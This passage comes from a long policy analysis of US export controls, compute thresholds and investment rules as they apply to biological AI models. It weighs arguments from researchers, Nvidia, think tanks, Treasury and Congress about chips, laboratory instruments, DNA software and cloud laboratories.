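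The people who build these tools are also hard to regulate as a group. Only a few companies train frontier language models, and the White House started with seven of them when it negotiated voluntary safety commitments in 2023. But biological tools come from university groups and start-ups in many countries. Moulange and colleagues point out that a regulator would have to spend more to check compliance, that many governments would have to agree on similar rules, and that small laboratories often lack the money and expertise for measures such as strong cybersecurity. Many of these laboratories also publish their model weights, and published weights mostly fall outside the export rules.

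Moulange and colleagues do want governments to act, and they pick out seven of the 25 measures they list as the most promising. These include testing models for dangerous capabilities, limiting who can use the riskiest ones, screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing laboratory equipment. Such measures apply to a finished model or to attempts to turn a design into a physical organism, and they work the same way however many chips were used in training.

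### What a narrow rule leaves uncovered

A small model can be dangerous too, and a rule about large-scale training won't cover it. Heim and Koessler accept this and leave such models to other regulation. Moulange and colleagues rely on their list of measures, but they admit that people disagree sharply about how well the existing ones work, and developers were adopting some of them only voluntarily. Narrow chip controls are therefore only as safe as the measures that go with them, and governments that keep controls narrow without ever requiring DNA screening or model testing will have left biological risks unaddressed.

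A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily fill the gap, though. Moulange and colleagues expect misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. A state weapons programme could still get $10,000 and eight old chips, so the lower threshold would mostly create paperwork for people who obey the law.

The US Treasury, which regulates American investment in foreign technology companies, presents a more awkward challenge. Its current rules sort investments in Chinese AI companies partly by how much compute the companies' models use and partly by what the models are for. In October 2026 it proposed to drop both tests and prohibit covered investments in any company from a "country of concern" that develops any AI system. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), Treasury's reason was that "no single measure, benchmark, or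 threshold is currently sufficient" to distinguish advanced models, and that end uses had become harder to isolate. The proposal would also add biotechnology as a prohibited sector. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) lists vaccines, gene therapies, sequencing technology and bioinformatics tools among the activities it could cover.

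If Treasury is right that no number picks out the models that matter, a high threshold looks more like a guess than careful targeting. But a broad rule is easier to comply with in investment than in computing. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments in the programme's first 21 months, and investors in deals like these generally have lawyers. Laboratories buy and rent chips far more often, in much smaller amounts. Treasury also still seems to accept some thresholds, since it helped write the November rule on foreign data centres, which depends on one. That threshold is based on the amount of hardware, which is easier to measure than how advanced a model is. The investment rule is still a proposal, and Congress did not require Treasury to make it this broad.

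#### What would change their minds

Under Heim and Koessler's two tests, the case for a compute threshold in biology would be stronger if researchers showed that risk rises steadily with training compute in biological models, and if only a few developers could reach the dangerous level. Large sequence models are the most likely to meet both conditions. Moulange and colleagues' objection would be much weaker if the best design tools came to need thousands of advanced chips, as frontier language models do.

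An accident or attack involving a cheap model would probably not persuade supporters of this position to extend chip controls, because those controls can't stop someone from training a model for $10,000. They would more likely ask for compulsory DNA screening or limits on who can download such models.

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold lets through more capable models, which is a harder problem for this position. Lowering the threshold keeps up with the risk but extends the controls to start-ups and academics. Heim and Koessler discuss raising it instead to limit the burden, and they acknowledge that a government that does so accepts more risk. Anyone who wants to spare laboratories regardless of capability should probably acknowledge this too.

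### The case against chip controls in general

Chip companies make a broader argument. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded that the United States wins by competing and by sharing its technology with the world. He said the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, complained that the rule would give up strategic markets, Fortune (2025) reported. China provided 17 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at the time. Nvidia later also lobbied against the November 2026 rule on rented computing, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

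Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, gave the fullest version of this argument in remarks he prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December. According to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he argued that restrictions on American suppliers give Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, a protected home market. Huawei uses it to improve its chips and establish its own technical standards, then sells both abroad. He said the United States therefore loses both sales and influence over how other countries build AI. Huang compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States has already lost the lead to China. But he also said that "national security must set the boundaries", so he is not asking for an end to all controls.

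Policy analysts with no chips to sell have made related arguments. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute, predicts that controls on hardware alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI. It gives three reasons:

- Demand for chips is so high that smugglers and middlemen will keep finding ways to supply them.
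- Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals, despite the controls.
- A country also benefits from AI by spreading it through the economy, and smaller models that don't need the best chips are often good enough for this.

The third reason probably applies to biology more than to most fields, because so many biological models are small. But Chatham House calls export controls a key tool. It wants governments to combine them with compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on which queries people can run on a model and at what scale. Limits on queries could involve governments in biologists' work much more closely than chip controls do, so someone who wants to leave laboratories alone can't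 simply adopt all of these measures.

Others go further. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that export controls offer "a temporary head start" at best. An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" for controlling AI models. It argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening, and cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. But traffic also depends on price, so a cheap model can win most of it without being the most capable.

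### What the controls have cost in trade

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from about 95 per cent before the controls, a figure reported in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), to zero. The market research firm IDC counted shipments and found a smaller fall, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). The 2026 figures below are IDC's. The 2025 figures, except Huawei's, are calculated from the percentage changes IDC reported.

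| AI accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All graphics processors | about 1,340,000 | 991,000 |
| All other accelerators | about 570,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Total | about 1,900,000 | 2,008,000 |

Nvidia lost a lot of sales, many of them to Chinese companies, but it still had 34 per cent of the market, compared with Huawei's 28 per cent, according to IDC. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether the total included smuggled chips.

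Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong rose from $2.97 billion in the quarter ending October 2025 to $11.05 billion a year later, according to Reuters' *Comment le redressement de Nvidia en Chine* (2026), which attributes the recovery to less powerful chips and software. This rise is consistent with the fall in shipments, because the figures cover different periods and Chinese companies also buy chips for use abroad. "Zero" may be a fair description of Nvidia's business in China in its most advanced chips, but not of its business there as a whole.

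Nvidia hasn't suffered much as a company either. Its total revenue in the later quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent from a year earlier according to Tao and Chi (2026), *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. Nvidia can probably find other buyers for many of the chips it can't sell in Shanghai. Huang's stronger point is that Huawei may have better chips and more foreign customers in the long run, which we can't judge from one year's accounts.

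Some of the future losses will result from Nvidia's own choice. IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. BIS had been willing to consider licences case by case since January, but that is little use to a Chinese hospital if Nvidia won't sell the chip.

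The controls may also have hurt other industries by provoking Chinese retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Asia Society describes China's licensing regime of 4 April 2025 for seven rare earths as a response to American controls on advanced computing. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* instead attributes it to the tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier, which seems more likely given the timing. But CSIS also reports that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the Commerce Department issued its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the Chinese measures affected every country. Chip policy therefore seems to have contributed to the disruption of trade, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the tariffs.

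### What they have cost in medical research

The evidence that the rule would harm research is much weaker. In a statement that TechPowerUp (2025) reproduces, Finkle said that universities and companies around the world were using AI to advance healthcare and agriculture, and that this progress was "now in jeopardy". He gave no figures for how much research the rule would delay or prevent. The rule's low-volume exception would also have spared most universities outside the restricted countries.

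Biotechnology trade bodies have also warned about export controls, but they were objecting to controls on biology itself. BioCentury's *BIO, NVCA urge U.S. to ensure export controls won't hinder innovation* describes their response when the Commerce Department was deciding which "emerging technologies" to control. BIO, the main American biotechnology association, asked the department to consider the full effect on US leadership in biotechnology before it controlled specific biotechnologies. The National Venture Capital Association warned more bluntly that too broad a definition might harm innovation. Neither warning included an estimate of the harm, and neither shows that a shortage of AI chips has held up a drug or ended a collaboration.

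Procurement records offer some indirect evidence. Baptista (2026), in *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents for Reuters and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. Universities were among the institutions involved. The total includes buildings, power systems and projects that were only planned, and Baptista couldn't establish how the chips had reached their users, or in one case whether they had arrived. Reuters also found growing demand from Chinese universities and research institutes for Nvidia's weaker products. After Huang resigned, some customers began cancelling orders for one of these products, a workstation graphics card, because they feared that the US or Chinese government would block it.

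The controls have left researchers in China with weaker chips or uncertain supplies, and some have probably lost time. No one knows how much this has set back medical research. Measuring it would require data on how long hospitals and universities wait for licences and how often BIS refuses them, or a comparison of Chinese biology that needs a lot of computing with biology that doesn't, before and after October 2022. Without such evidence, the claim that the controls harm medicine is plausible but unproven.

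### Whether lost sales mean lost security

Supporters of the controls reply that this is the wrong thing to count. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that selling China the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. He has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

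The reply seems right but incomplete. Export controls work by preventing sales, so sales would be lost whether the controls were succeeding or failing. The security question is whether buyers found equivalent chips elsewhere, and IDC's figures suggest that Chinese buyers only partly did. The total number of accelerators shipped in China rose by about 5 per cent in a year, while Nvidia's worldwide revenue roughly doubled. Chinese chips also still perform worse than Nvidia's best, so counting units probably overstates how much computing power the replacements provide. But the count leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it may leave out smuggled ones. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's success shows that a good team can do a lot with limited hardware, but it doesn't show what the same team would have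 done with more.

Huang's argument about Huawei depends on whether China would have kept buying American chips if Washington had let it. A partial test came in January 2026, when BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 and Chinese customs agents received instructions to block the chip, according to the newsletter AI Central. Shanghai and other cities had already begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers. A supporter of controls can say that Beijing meant to replace Nvidia anyway, so the United States gave up little by restricting sales. Huang can answer that three years of restrictions had taught Beijing not to depend on an American supplier, and that relaxing them in 2026 was too late. The H200 episode is consistent with both explanations, and evidence of how hard China was already pushing its buyers towards domestic chips before October 2022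 would help more in deciding between them.

The analysts who think that controls fail should change their minds if the gap between American and Chinese models widens steadily and Chinese developers blame a lack of chips, or if Huawei proves unable to make enough good chips even with a protected market. Better enforcement and agreement among allies would remove some of Chatham House's objections, since it mainly opposes relying on hardware controls alone. Nvidia would be harder to persuade, because it earns money from the sales. But Huang has accepted that security comes first, so by his own standard, clear evidence that a licensed sale had helped a Chinese weapons programme should count against such sales.

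## The case for controls aimed at biology itself

Other people agree that most biological models need too little computing power for chip controls to matter much, and conclude that biology needs its own rules. They worry that such a model might still help someone design a toxin or help an army gain an advantage, and that a rule that applies only to very large clusters would not cover it.

One example is xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the developers trained it on 768 A100s in the first half of 2023, using about 6 × 10^23 operations. It beat smaller models on most benchmarks and showed promise at creating new proteins. The chips' aggregate TPP is about 3.8 million, less than a third of the threshold for BIS's new control on foreign data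 centres. A Chinese company could probably rent an identical cluster in Malaysia today without triggering that control, although BIS's older test could still apply if the cluster made up more than half of the data centre.

### Preventing weapons and keeping a lead

Some supporters of biology rules want to prevent biological weapons. Others want to stop China from overtaking the United States in biotechnology, or from using it to strengthen its army. Politicians often give both reasons at once, but the two goals require different rules. A rule against weapons should cover dangerous items and apply to buyers almost everywhere, since a terrorist group could order equipment from any country. A rule meant to protect the American lead needn't apply to buyers in countries such as Brazil, but it should cover whatever is most valuable to China's industry, which might well include products that a weapons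 rule would leave out, such as insulin.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, is a prominent source of the argument about China. In its 2025 report, quoted in a legal update on Mondaq, the commission warns that if China "gets there first, no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". It imagines genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers, and worries that China could develop a life-saving treatment first and use other countries' dependence on it as leverage. The soldiers are speculation, but the worry about leverage has more evidence behind it. China controls the starting materials for 94 per cent of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, according to the same update.

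Jack Burnham and Johanna Yang combine the two aims in *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They argue that certain laboratory instruments produce the data for AI systems that could design biological weapons, and that China's military can obtain research from civilian firms, including the genomics companies BGI and MGI Tech, through its close ties to them. As evidence of intent, they cite a leading Chinese military textbook that treats biology as a domain of "military struggle". The textbook shows that Chinese planners are interested in biology, but not that a biological AI model has improved any weapon.

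Members of both parties in Congress support the idea. Representatives John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, have sponsored limits on biotechnology deals with China. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, are among the sponsors of bills on DNA sequences.

The measures these people support or build on have very different triggers. The last column is a judgement based on the reasons officials and sponsors have given.

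| Measure | Trigger | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training a model on primarily biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Preventing misuse |
| Treasury's current investment rules | Investing in a Chinese developer of such a model above 10^24 operations | In force since January 2025 | Limiting China's military |
| Treasury's proposed investment rules | Investing in a company from a country of concern that does listed biotechnology or develops any AI | Proposed October 2026 | Both |
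| Control on DNA synthesiser software | Exporting the software | Took effect October 2021 | Preventing weapons |
| Control on cytometers and mass spectrometers | Exporting the listed instruments | Took effect January 2025 | Limiting China's military |
| DNA sequence bills | Sending digital synthetic sequences to countries such as China | Introduced December 2025 | Keeping a lead |
| Controls on cloud laboratories | Not yet defined | Suggested to officials June 2025 | Both |

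### The 10^23 threshold and the word "primarily"

Under Executive Order 14110, a developer that used more than 10^23 operations to train a model on "primarily biological sequence data" had to tell the government about its cybersecurity, safety testing and other precautions. It didn't need permission to train or export the model. While the order was in force, Epoch AI found more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold. xTrimoPGLM-100B used six times the threshold amount of computing, but its developers were in China and presumably had no duty to report.

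Epoch AI also noticed a gap in the definition. If less than half of a model's training data were biological, the lower threshold didn't seem to apply, and the developer had nothing to report until training reached the general threshold of 10^26 operations. One example was Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases but were mostly text.

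Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations on data that are 40 per cent DNA and protein sequences and 60 per cent English text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of data the model processes, so about 2 × 10^24 operations are spent on biological data, or 20 times the biological threshold. But the company would not have had to report the model, because the data are not primarily biological and the total is a twentieth of the general threshold of 10^26. A competitor that used 1.1 × 10^23 operations on only protein sequences would have had to report, although it did about an eighteenth as much training on biological data.

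Biological data can make up much less than 40 per cent of a model's training data and still include almost every public protein sequence. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, the small chunks into which developers split data. The public databases hold around seven billion protein sequences. If these average 200 letters and each letter is a token, they total 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14 per cent of the ten trillion.

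The definition also did not explain how to measure the share. A token of English is about four characters long, while a token of DNA is often a single letter. A data set that is 60 per cent DNA and 40 per cent English by tokens would then be about 27 per cent DNA by characters. A developer could have picked whichever count kept the DNA share below half.

Deliberately avoiding the reporting requirement would have been expensive, though, because a developer with a purely biological model would have had to add at least as much text as biological data, roughly doubling the cost of training. The gap mattered more for developers who wanted a mixed model anyway, such as one that can both design a protein and explain in English how to make it. Such a model may be more useful to an amateur than a pure sequence model, which makes it an awkward omission.

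A regulator could close the gap by counting only the operations spent on biological data. The 40 per cent model would then count as 2 × 10^24, well over the threshold. But a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on data that are 1 per cent biological would also exceed it, at 2 × 10^23. The regulator would have to decide whether it wanted reports from ordinary chatbot developers who had left some protein databases in their training data.

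### Treasury's lower limit for biology

After the executive order ended, a lower threshold for biology remained in the rules on American investment in China. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024), an American can't make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops an AI system using more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are primarily biological sequences. An investor has to notify Treasury about any system above 10^23. A hundred H100s at full rated speed would take about four months to reach 10^24. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) describes the 10^24 limit as part of the existing rules, which stay in effect until Treasury replaces them.

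The word "primarily" matters less here, because the two limits differ by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and because a notification requirement sits below both. Here is how the same model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, would fare under each set of rules, supposing first that an American company developed it and then that a Chinese company did:

| Share of biological data | American developer under Executive Order 14110 | American investor in the Chinese developer |
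|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | No report | Must notify Treasury |
| 60 per cent | Must report | Can't invest |

A purely biological model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B would require a notification, but it is too small for the ban.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that Treasury chose a compute threshold of 10^23 operations for notifications partly by looking at how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. That is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it does little to identify dangerous models. Regardless of compute, investors must also notify Treasury about AI systems designed for military uses, including the design of biological weapons, and can't invest if the system is exclusively for such a use. When a commenter asked Treasury not to disrupt cooperation with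 China in healthcare, education and agriculture, it refused to exempt whole sectors from notification.

### The October 2026 proposal on Chinese biotechnology

Treasury's plan to ban covered investments in Chinese developers of any AI system would remove both the compute limits and the word "primarily". According to Proskauer's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech And Chinese AI* (2026), a company would count as a developer even if it only "enhances or extends" another company's model. It wouldn't count if it adapted a ready-made model for internal, non-commercial use.

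The proposal would also make biotechnology a banned sector in its own right. The law behind it, the COINS Act of December 2025, names five technologies. Biotechnology isn't among them, but the law lets Treasury add technologies that enable a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Moolenaar wrote to Treasury in May 2026 urging it to add biotechnology "as soon as possible", and Treasury did so in October.

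WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion Of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) gives the list. Some items are obviously connected to weapons, such as controlled toxins, novel toxins and explosives made with biological systems. Others are tools, including sequencing machines, bioinformatics software and laboratory robots. The list also includes brain-computer interfaces, biofuels and pharmaceuticals made with biological systems. A Chinese company that makes insulin in engineered yeast would therefore be as off-limits to American investors as one that makes a new toxin.

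Treasury cites biological weapons, supply chains, and military and surveillance uses, so it has both aims. The insulin maker is hard to explain as a weapons risk, but makes more sense if the aim is to stop American money and expertise from building up a competing industry, or one that Americans will depend on.

Treasury seems unsure how broad the restrictions should be. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* quotes Treasury's admission that they could undermine national security if they caused "significant public health risks" or hurt American companies. Treasury has asked whether they should cover only frontier pharmaceuticals. John Crowley, who heads the trade association BIO and has himself warned about China's biotech sector, responded that "we cannot restrict our way to success".

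The US Treasury set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for comments on the proposal. It must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, according to Jones Day's *Treasury Draft Regulations Would Prohibit Certain U.S. Investments in Biotech Sector* (2026). National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists whether the proposal covers ordinary life-science work as an open question.

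#### What the investment ban leaves out

American drug companies could still pay Chinese companies for the rights to their drugs, because Treasury has left licensing deals out. This is a big omission if the aim is to keep American money out of Chinese biotech. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) puts the value of drugs licensed out of China at about $136 billion in 2025. These deals usually include milestone payments and royalties, though, so much of that money may never be paid.

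Moolenaar and Dingell's Biotech Investment National Security Act, introduced in the House in June 2026 and in the Senate in August, would subject licensing deals to Treasury review. It would do little about biological weapons, since licensing a drug to a pharmaceutical company is an unlikely first step toward making one. But it might protect the United States' lead in the areas where its companies are buying Chinese drugs, if it still has one there.

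### Software for making DNA

In October 2021, BIS created control number 2D352, the oldest control in the table and the one most clearly about weapons. It covers software designed for certain DNA synthesisers, which build DNA molecules from a sequence on a computer, and for assemblers, which join pieces of DNA together. The software is controlled if it is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021) that someone could use such software to make a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining the controlled organism or its genes.

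BIS controls this software for reasons of anti-terrorism and of chemical and biological weapons, the second of which is missing from its entry for AI chips. A manufacturer can build a check into a benchtop synthesiser's software so that the machine will not make dangerous sequences. One member of the public who commented on the rule pointed out a further risk, that hackers can work out how to disable the check if anyone can easily get the software.

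The entry probably doesn't cover a model like Evo 2, which can generate a DNA sequence but wasn't designed for a synthesiser. Its developers also published its weights, and published software is mostly outside the EAR. Developers can therefore usually export a model that generates DNA sequences anywhere, even though BIS controls a program that turns a digital sequence into DNA.

### Instruments that produce training data

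In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to restrict the data that biological models learn from by controlling two kinds of instrument. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) covers the more capable flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at high speed. It also covers certain mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weighing them, if they are specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the analysis of whole proteins instead of fragments.

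BIS argues that these instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", in which AI can find patterns that a country could use for military advantage. BIS refers to evidence that "certain countries" are pursuing this, but does not describe the evidence in its announcement.

WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) explains that BIS moved the instruments from a lightly controlled entry to a new one, 3A069. Exporters now need a licence for every destination outside Country Group A:1, which includes close American allies, and BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial. The reasons for control are national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism, which makes this a control on military strength in BIS's own scheme. Biological weapons are not among the reasons, although FDD mentions them in defending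 the rule.

Controlling data has an advantage over controlling compute. If data quality matters as much for specialised biological tools as Heim and Koessler think, withholding the machines that produce good data could affect models too small for any compute threshold to catch.

But these instruments produce little of the data used to train today's sequence models. Epoch AI found that researchers infer most known protein sequences from DNA or RNA read by sequencing machines. Experimental protein structures come from other techniques, such as X-ray crystallography. Public databases also already hold billions of sequences. Denying China cytometers would therefore do almost nothing to stop another model like xTrimoPGLM-100B. It might hinder models that predict how whole cells behave, for which cytometers supply useful data. BIS seems to be betting that such models will matter.

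### DNA sequences and cloud laboratories

Nellis (2025), in the Reuters article *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls*, reported that three senators and two representatives had introduced bills that, if passed, would require American companies to get a licence before sending digital sequences of synthetic DNA to countries such as China and Russia.

Today, a Boston company that uses AI to design a new enzyme can usually email the sequence to a Chinese contractor to have it made. Under the bills it would need a licence first, even if the enzyme were for laundry detergent. The gene for a typical enzyme is around a thousand letters long, about the length of a paragraph, so BIS would have little chance of noticing if someone sent one without a licence. It would have to rely mostly on companies obeying the rule.

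Cotton said that the aim was to deny China "the intellectual property that drives American biotech innovation". The bills fit that aim better than the aim of preventing weapons. As Nellis describes them, they concern new sequences from biotech research, so they would seem not to cover the published genome of a natural virus. Limits on access to pathogen data are a separate idea. Companies already have a strong incentive to keep valuable designs secret from competitors, so the licence would mainly affect them when they had decided to share.

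In a cloud laboratory, customers specify experiments over the internet, robots perform them, and the customers receive the results. *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reported that a biology and security researcher had told a Commerce Department advisory committee that export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics could help the United States stay ahead. A cloud laboratory could help a Chinese company test thousands of AI-designed proteins, and it could also help someone who has a dangerous design but no laboratory skills.

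Controlling exports of the robots would be legally simple, but controlling their use from abroad would raise the same problem as rented chips, because a customer in Beijing who runs an experiment in California receives only data. BIS avoided this problem for foreign data centres by attaching conditions to exported chips, but that wouldn't work for a laboratory in California because its equipment isn't exported.

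Cloud laboratory operators can see much more of what their customers are doing than data centre operators can, because they supply the reagents and run the protocols. Requiring them to screen customers and experiments might therefore work better than requiring export licences, at least against weapons. Treasury has meanwhile proposed an investment ban. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026), the ban covers "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", so American investors couldn't help fund a Chinese cloud laboratory.

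### How quickly the lists go out of date

Critics say that biology moves too fast for control lists, and they have a good case when it comes to compute thresholds. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown by a factor of eight to ten a year. At that rate, if a typical model used a tenth of the threshold, its successor would exceed the threshold about a year later. Treasury wrote in 2024 that its thresholds would probably need to change with the technology, and two years later it proposed to drop them.

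Lists of equipment have a similar problem when they rely on numerical thresholds. Treasury's proposal covers flow cytometers with 26 or more detectors, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling one with 25. Controls that describe what an item does stay effective for longer. The 2021 entry for DNA software contains no number that could become obsolete, and it automatically covers new programs that do the same job for a listed machine.

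A biology list can be written to last, but only with descriptions that also cover more harmless products. A commenter complained in 2021 that the words "capable of" could cover software whose main purpose was something else, and that an exporter might not know about the capability. BIS replied that an entry limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". That's probably right, since hardly anyone would advertise such a program.

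### Who else sells the instruments

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The 2021 software control handles this problem fairly well because BIS adopted it to implement a decision by the Australia Group. The group's members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree to control the same items that could help make chemical or biological weapons. American exporters generally don't need a licence to sell the software to other member countries. China isn't a member, so a Chinese supplier could still undercut the control.

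The 2025 instrument controls are more exposed to foreign substitutes because BIS announced them as an American measure, with no matching decision by other governments. A cytometer that a Japanese company makes without American parts or technology may be outside BIS's reach. Burnham and Yang want Congress to encourage an international forum on biotechnology security, which suggests that they don't think the United States can do this alone. They should lose confidence in the controls if Chinese laboratories start to publish equally large and detailed data sets using other countries' machines, and critics of the controls should reconsider if China's data sets stay noticeably smaller where the listed instruments matter most.

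Capital is even easier to replace than a mass spectrometer, because a Chinese biotech company can raise money at home or from investors in other countries. Treasury argues that American investors also bring contacts, management help and prestige, which is plausible for a start-up but less convincing for a large drug company that already sells to half of America's pharmaceutical industry.

### Civilian users

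Most people who use these tools are doing ordinary research or medicine. If a Chinese children's hospital wanted an advanced cytometer to study leukaemia, BIS would start from a presumption of denial unless the machine was an exempt medical device. BIS exempts devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and some lower-risk ones. This probably protects much routine diagnosis, but not research that uses other instruments.

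Supporters answer that a civilian buyer in China may pass technology to the army, willingly or not. If that is true of every buyer, it justifies controls on almost any useful technology, so the argument needs evidence about particular organisations. The US government doesn't always have good evidence. In June 2026 the Department of War put WuXi AppTec, a large contractor to Western drug companies, on its list of Chinese military companies. In August a court found that WuXi was likely to win its challenge, and the department took it off the list to comply with the court's order. The case isn't over, and the department could list the company again.

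The controls could hurt American patients as well. Legal 500 cites a 2024 survey by BIO in which 79 per cent of 124 biopharmaceutical companies had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. About half said moving production of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years. These figures give people who fear dependence on China a reason to start reducing it now, but they are also a reason to go slowly. Congress took something like this view in the BIOSECURE Act of 2025, which will stop federal agencies from buying from listed biotechnology companies. Its prohibitions aren't in force yet, and existing arrangements may continue until about 2033.

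A narrower approach is to restrict named military users and leave civilian ones, such as the children's hospital, alone. In December 2021, BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, from a mass spectrometer to a freezer. Together with the existing controls on weapons uses, which the May 2025 guidance applied to AI training, such listings cover many of the cases that most worry supporters of controls. But BIS has to know who the military users are, and a weapons programme can order through an unknown company. That is the best argument for also controlling a few items by what they can do, as BIS did with DNA synthesiser software, though it doesn't justify controls on products like insulin.

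## The case for restricting computing power whatever it is used for

A government that restricts DNA synthesisers knows roughly what it is preventing, because the machines make DNA. AI chips can be used for almost anything, so some officials and members of Congress conclude that rules should restrict the chips themselves and give little weight to the buyer's plans. In their view, a Chinese cancer institute that wants a large cluster for genomics should face the same restrictions as the internet company Tencent, because Tencent could use the same cluster.

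Supporters of this position would restrict chips according to their power and type, and hardly anyone wants to restrict every chip. Their main bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026 excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It would probably not cover the workstation graphics cards that Chinese universities have been buying, but it would cover a server with eight H100s, whoever bought it.

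### Sullivan's speech and the rule that followed

President Biden's national security adviser gave an early version of the reasoning a few weeks before the first chip controls. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and described leadership in each as a national security imperative. Sullivan also announced that export controls would no longer aim only to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For some technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

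The rule BIS issued in October 2022 covered only computing. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in a client alert on Mondaq that the rule largely carried out the export-control part of Sullivan's speech but did not address biotechnology or clean energy. The administration may have thought chip controls would slow Chinese biology anyway, since Sullivan had said that advances in computing were producing discoveries in almost every scientific field. But he discussed biotechnology mostly as something to invest in at home, and his example of a field where the US should seek the largest possible lead was chips. His speech is good evidence that the White House wanted broad chip controls, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to hold back Chinese biology.

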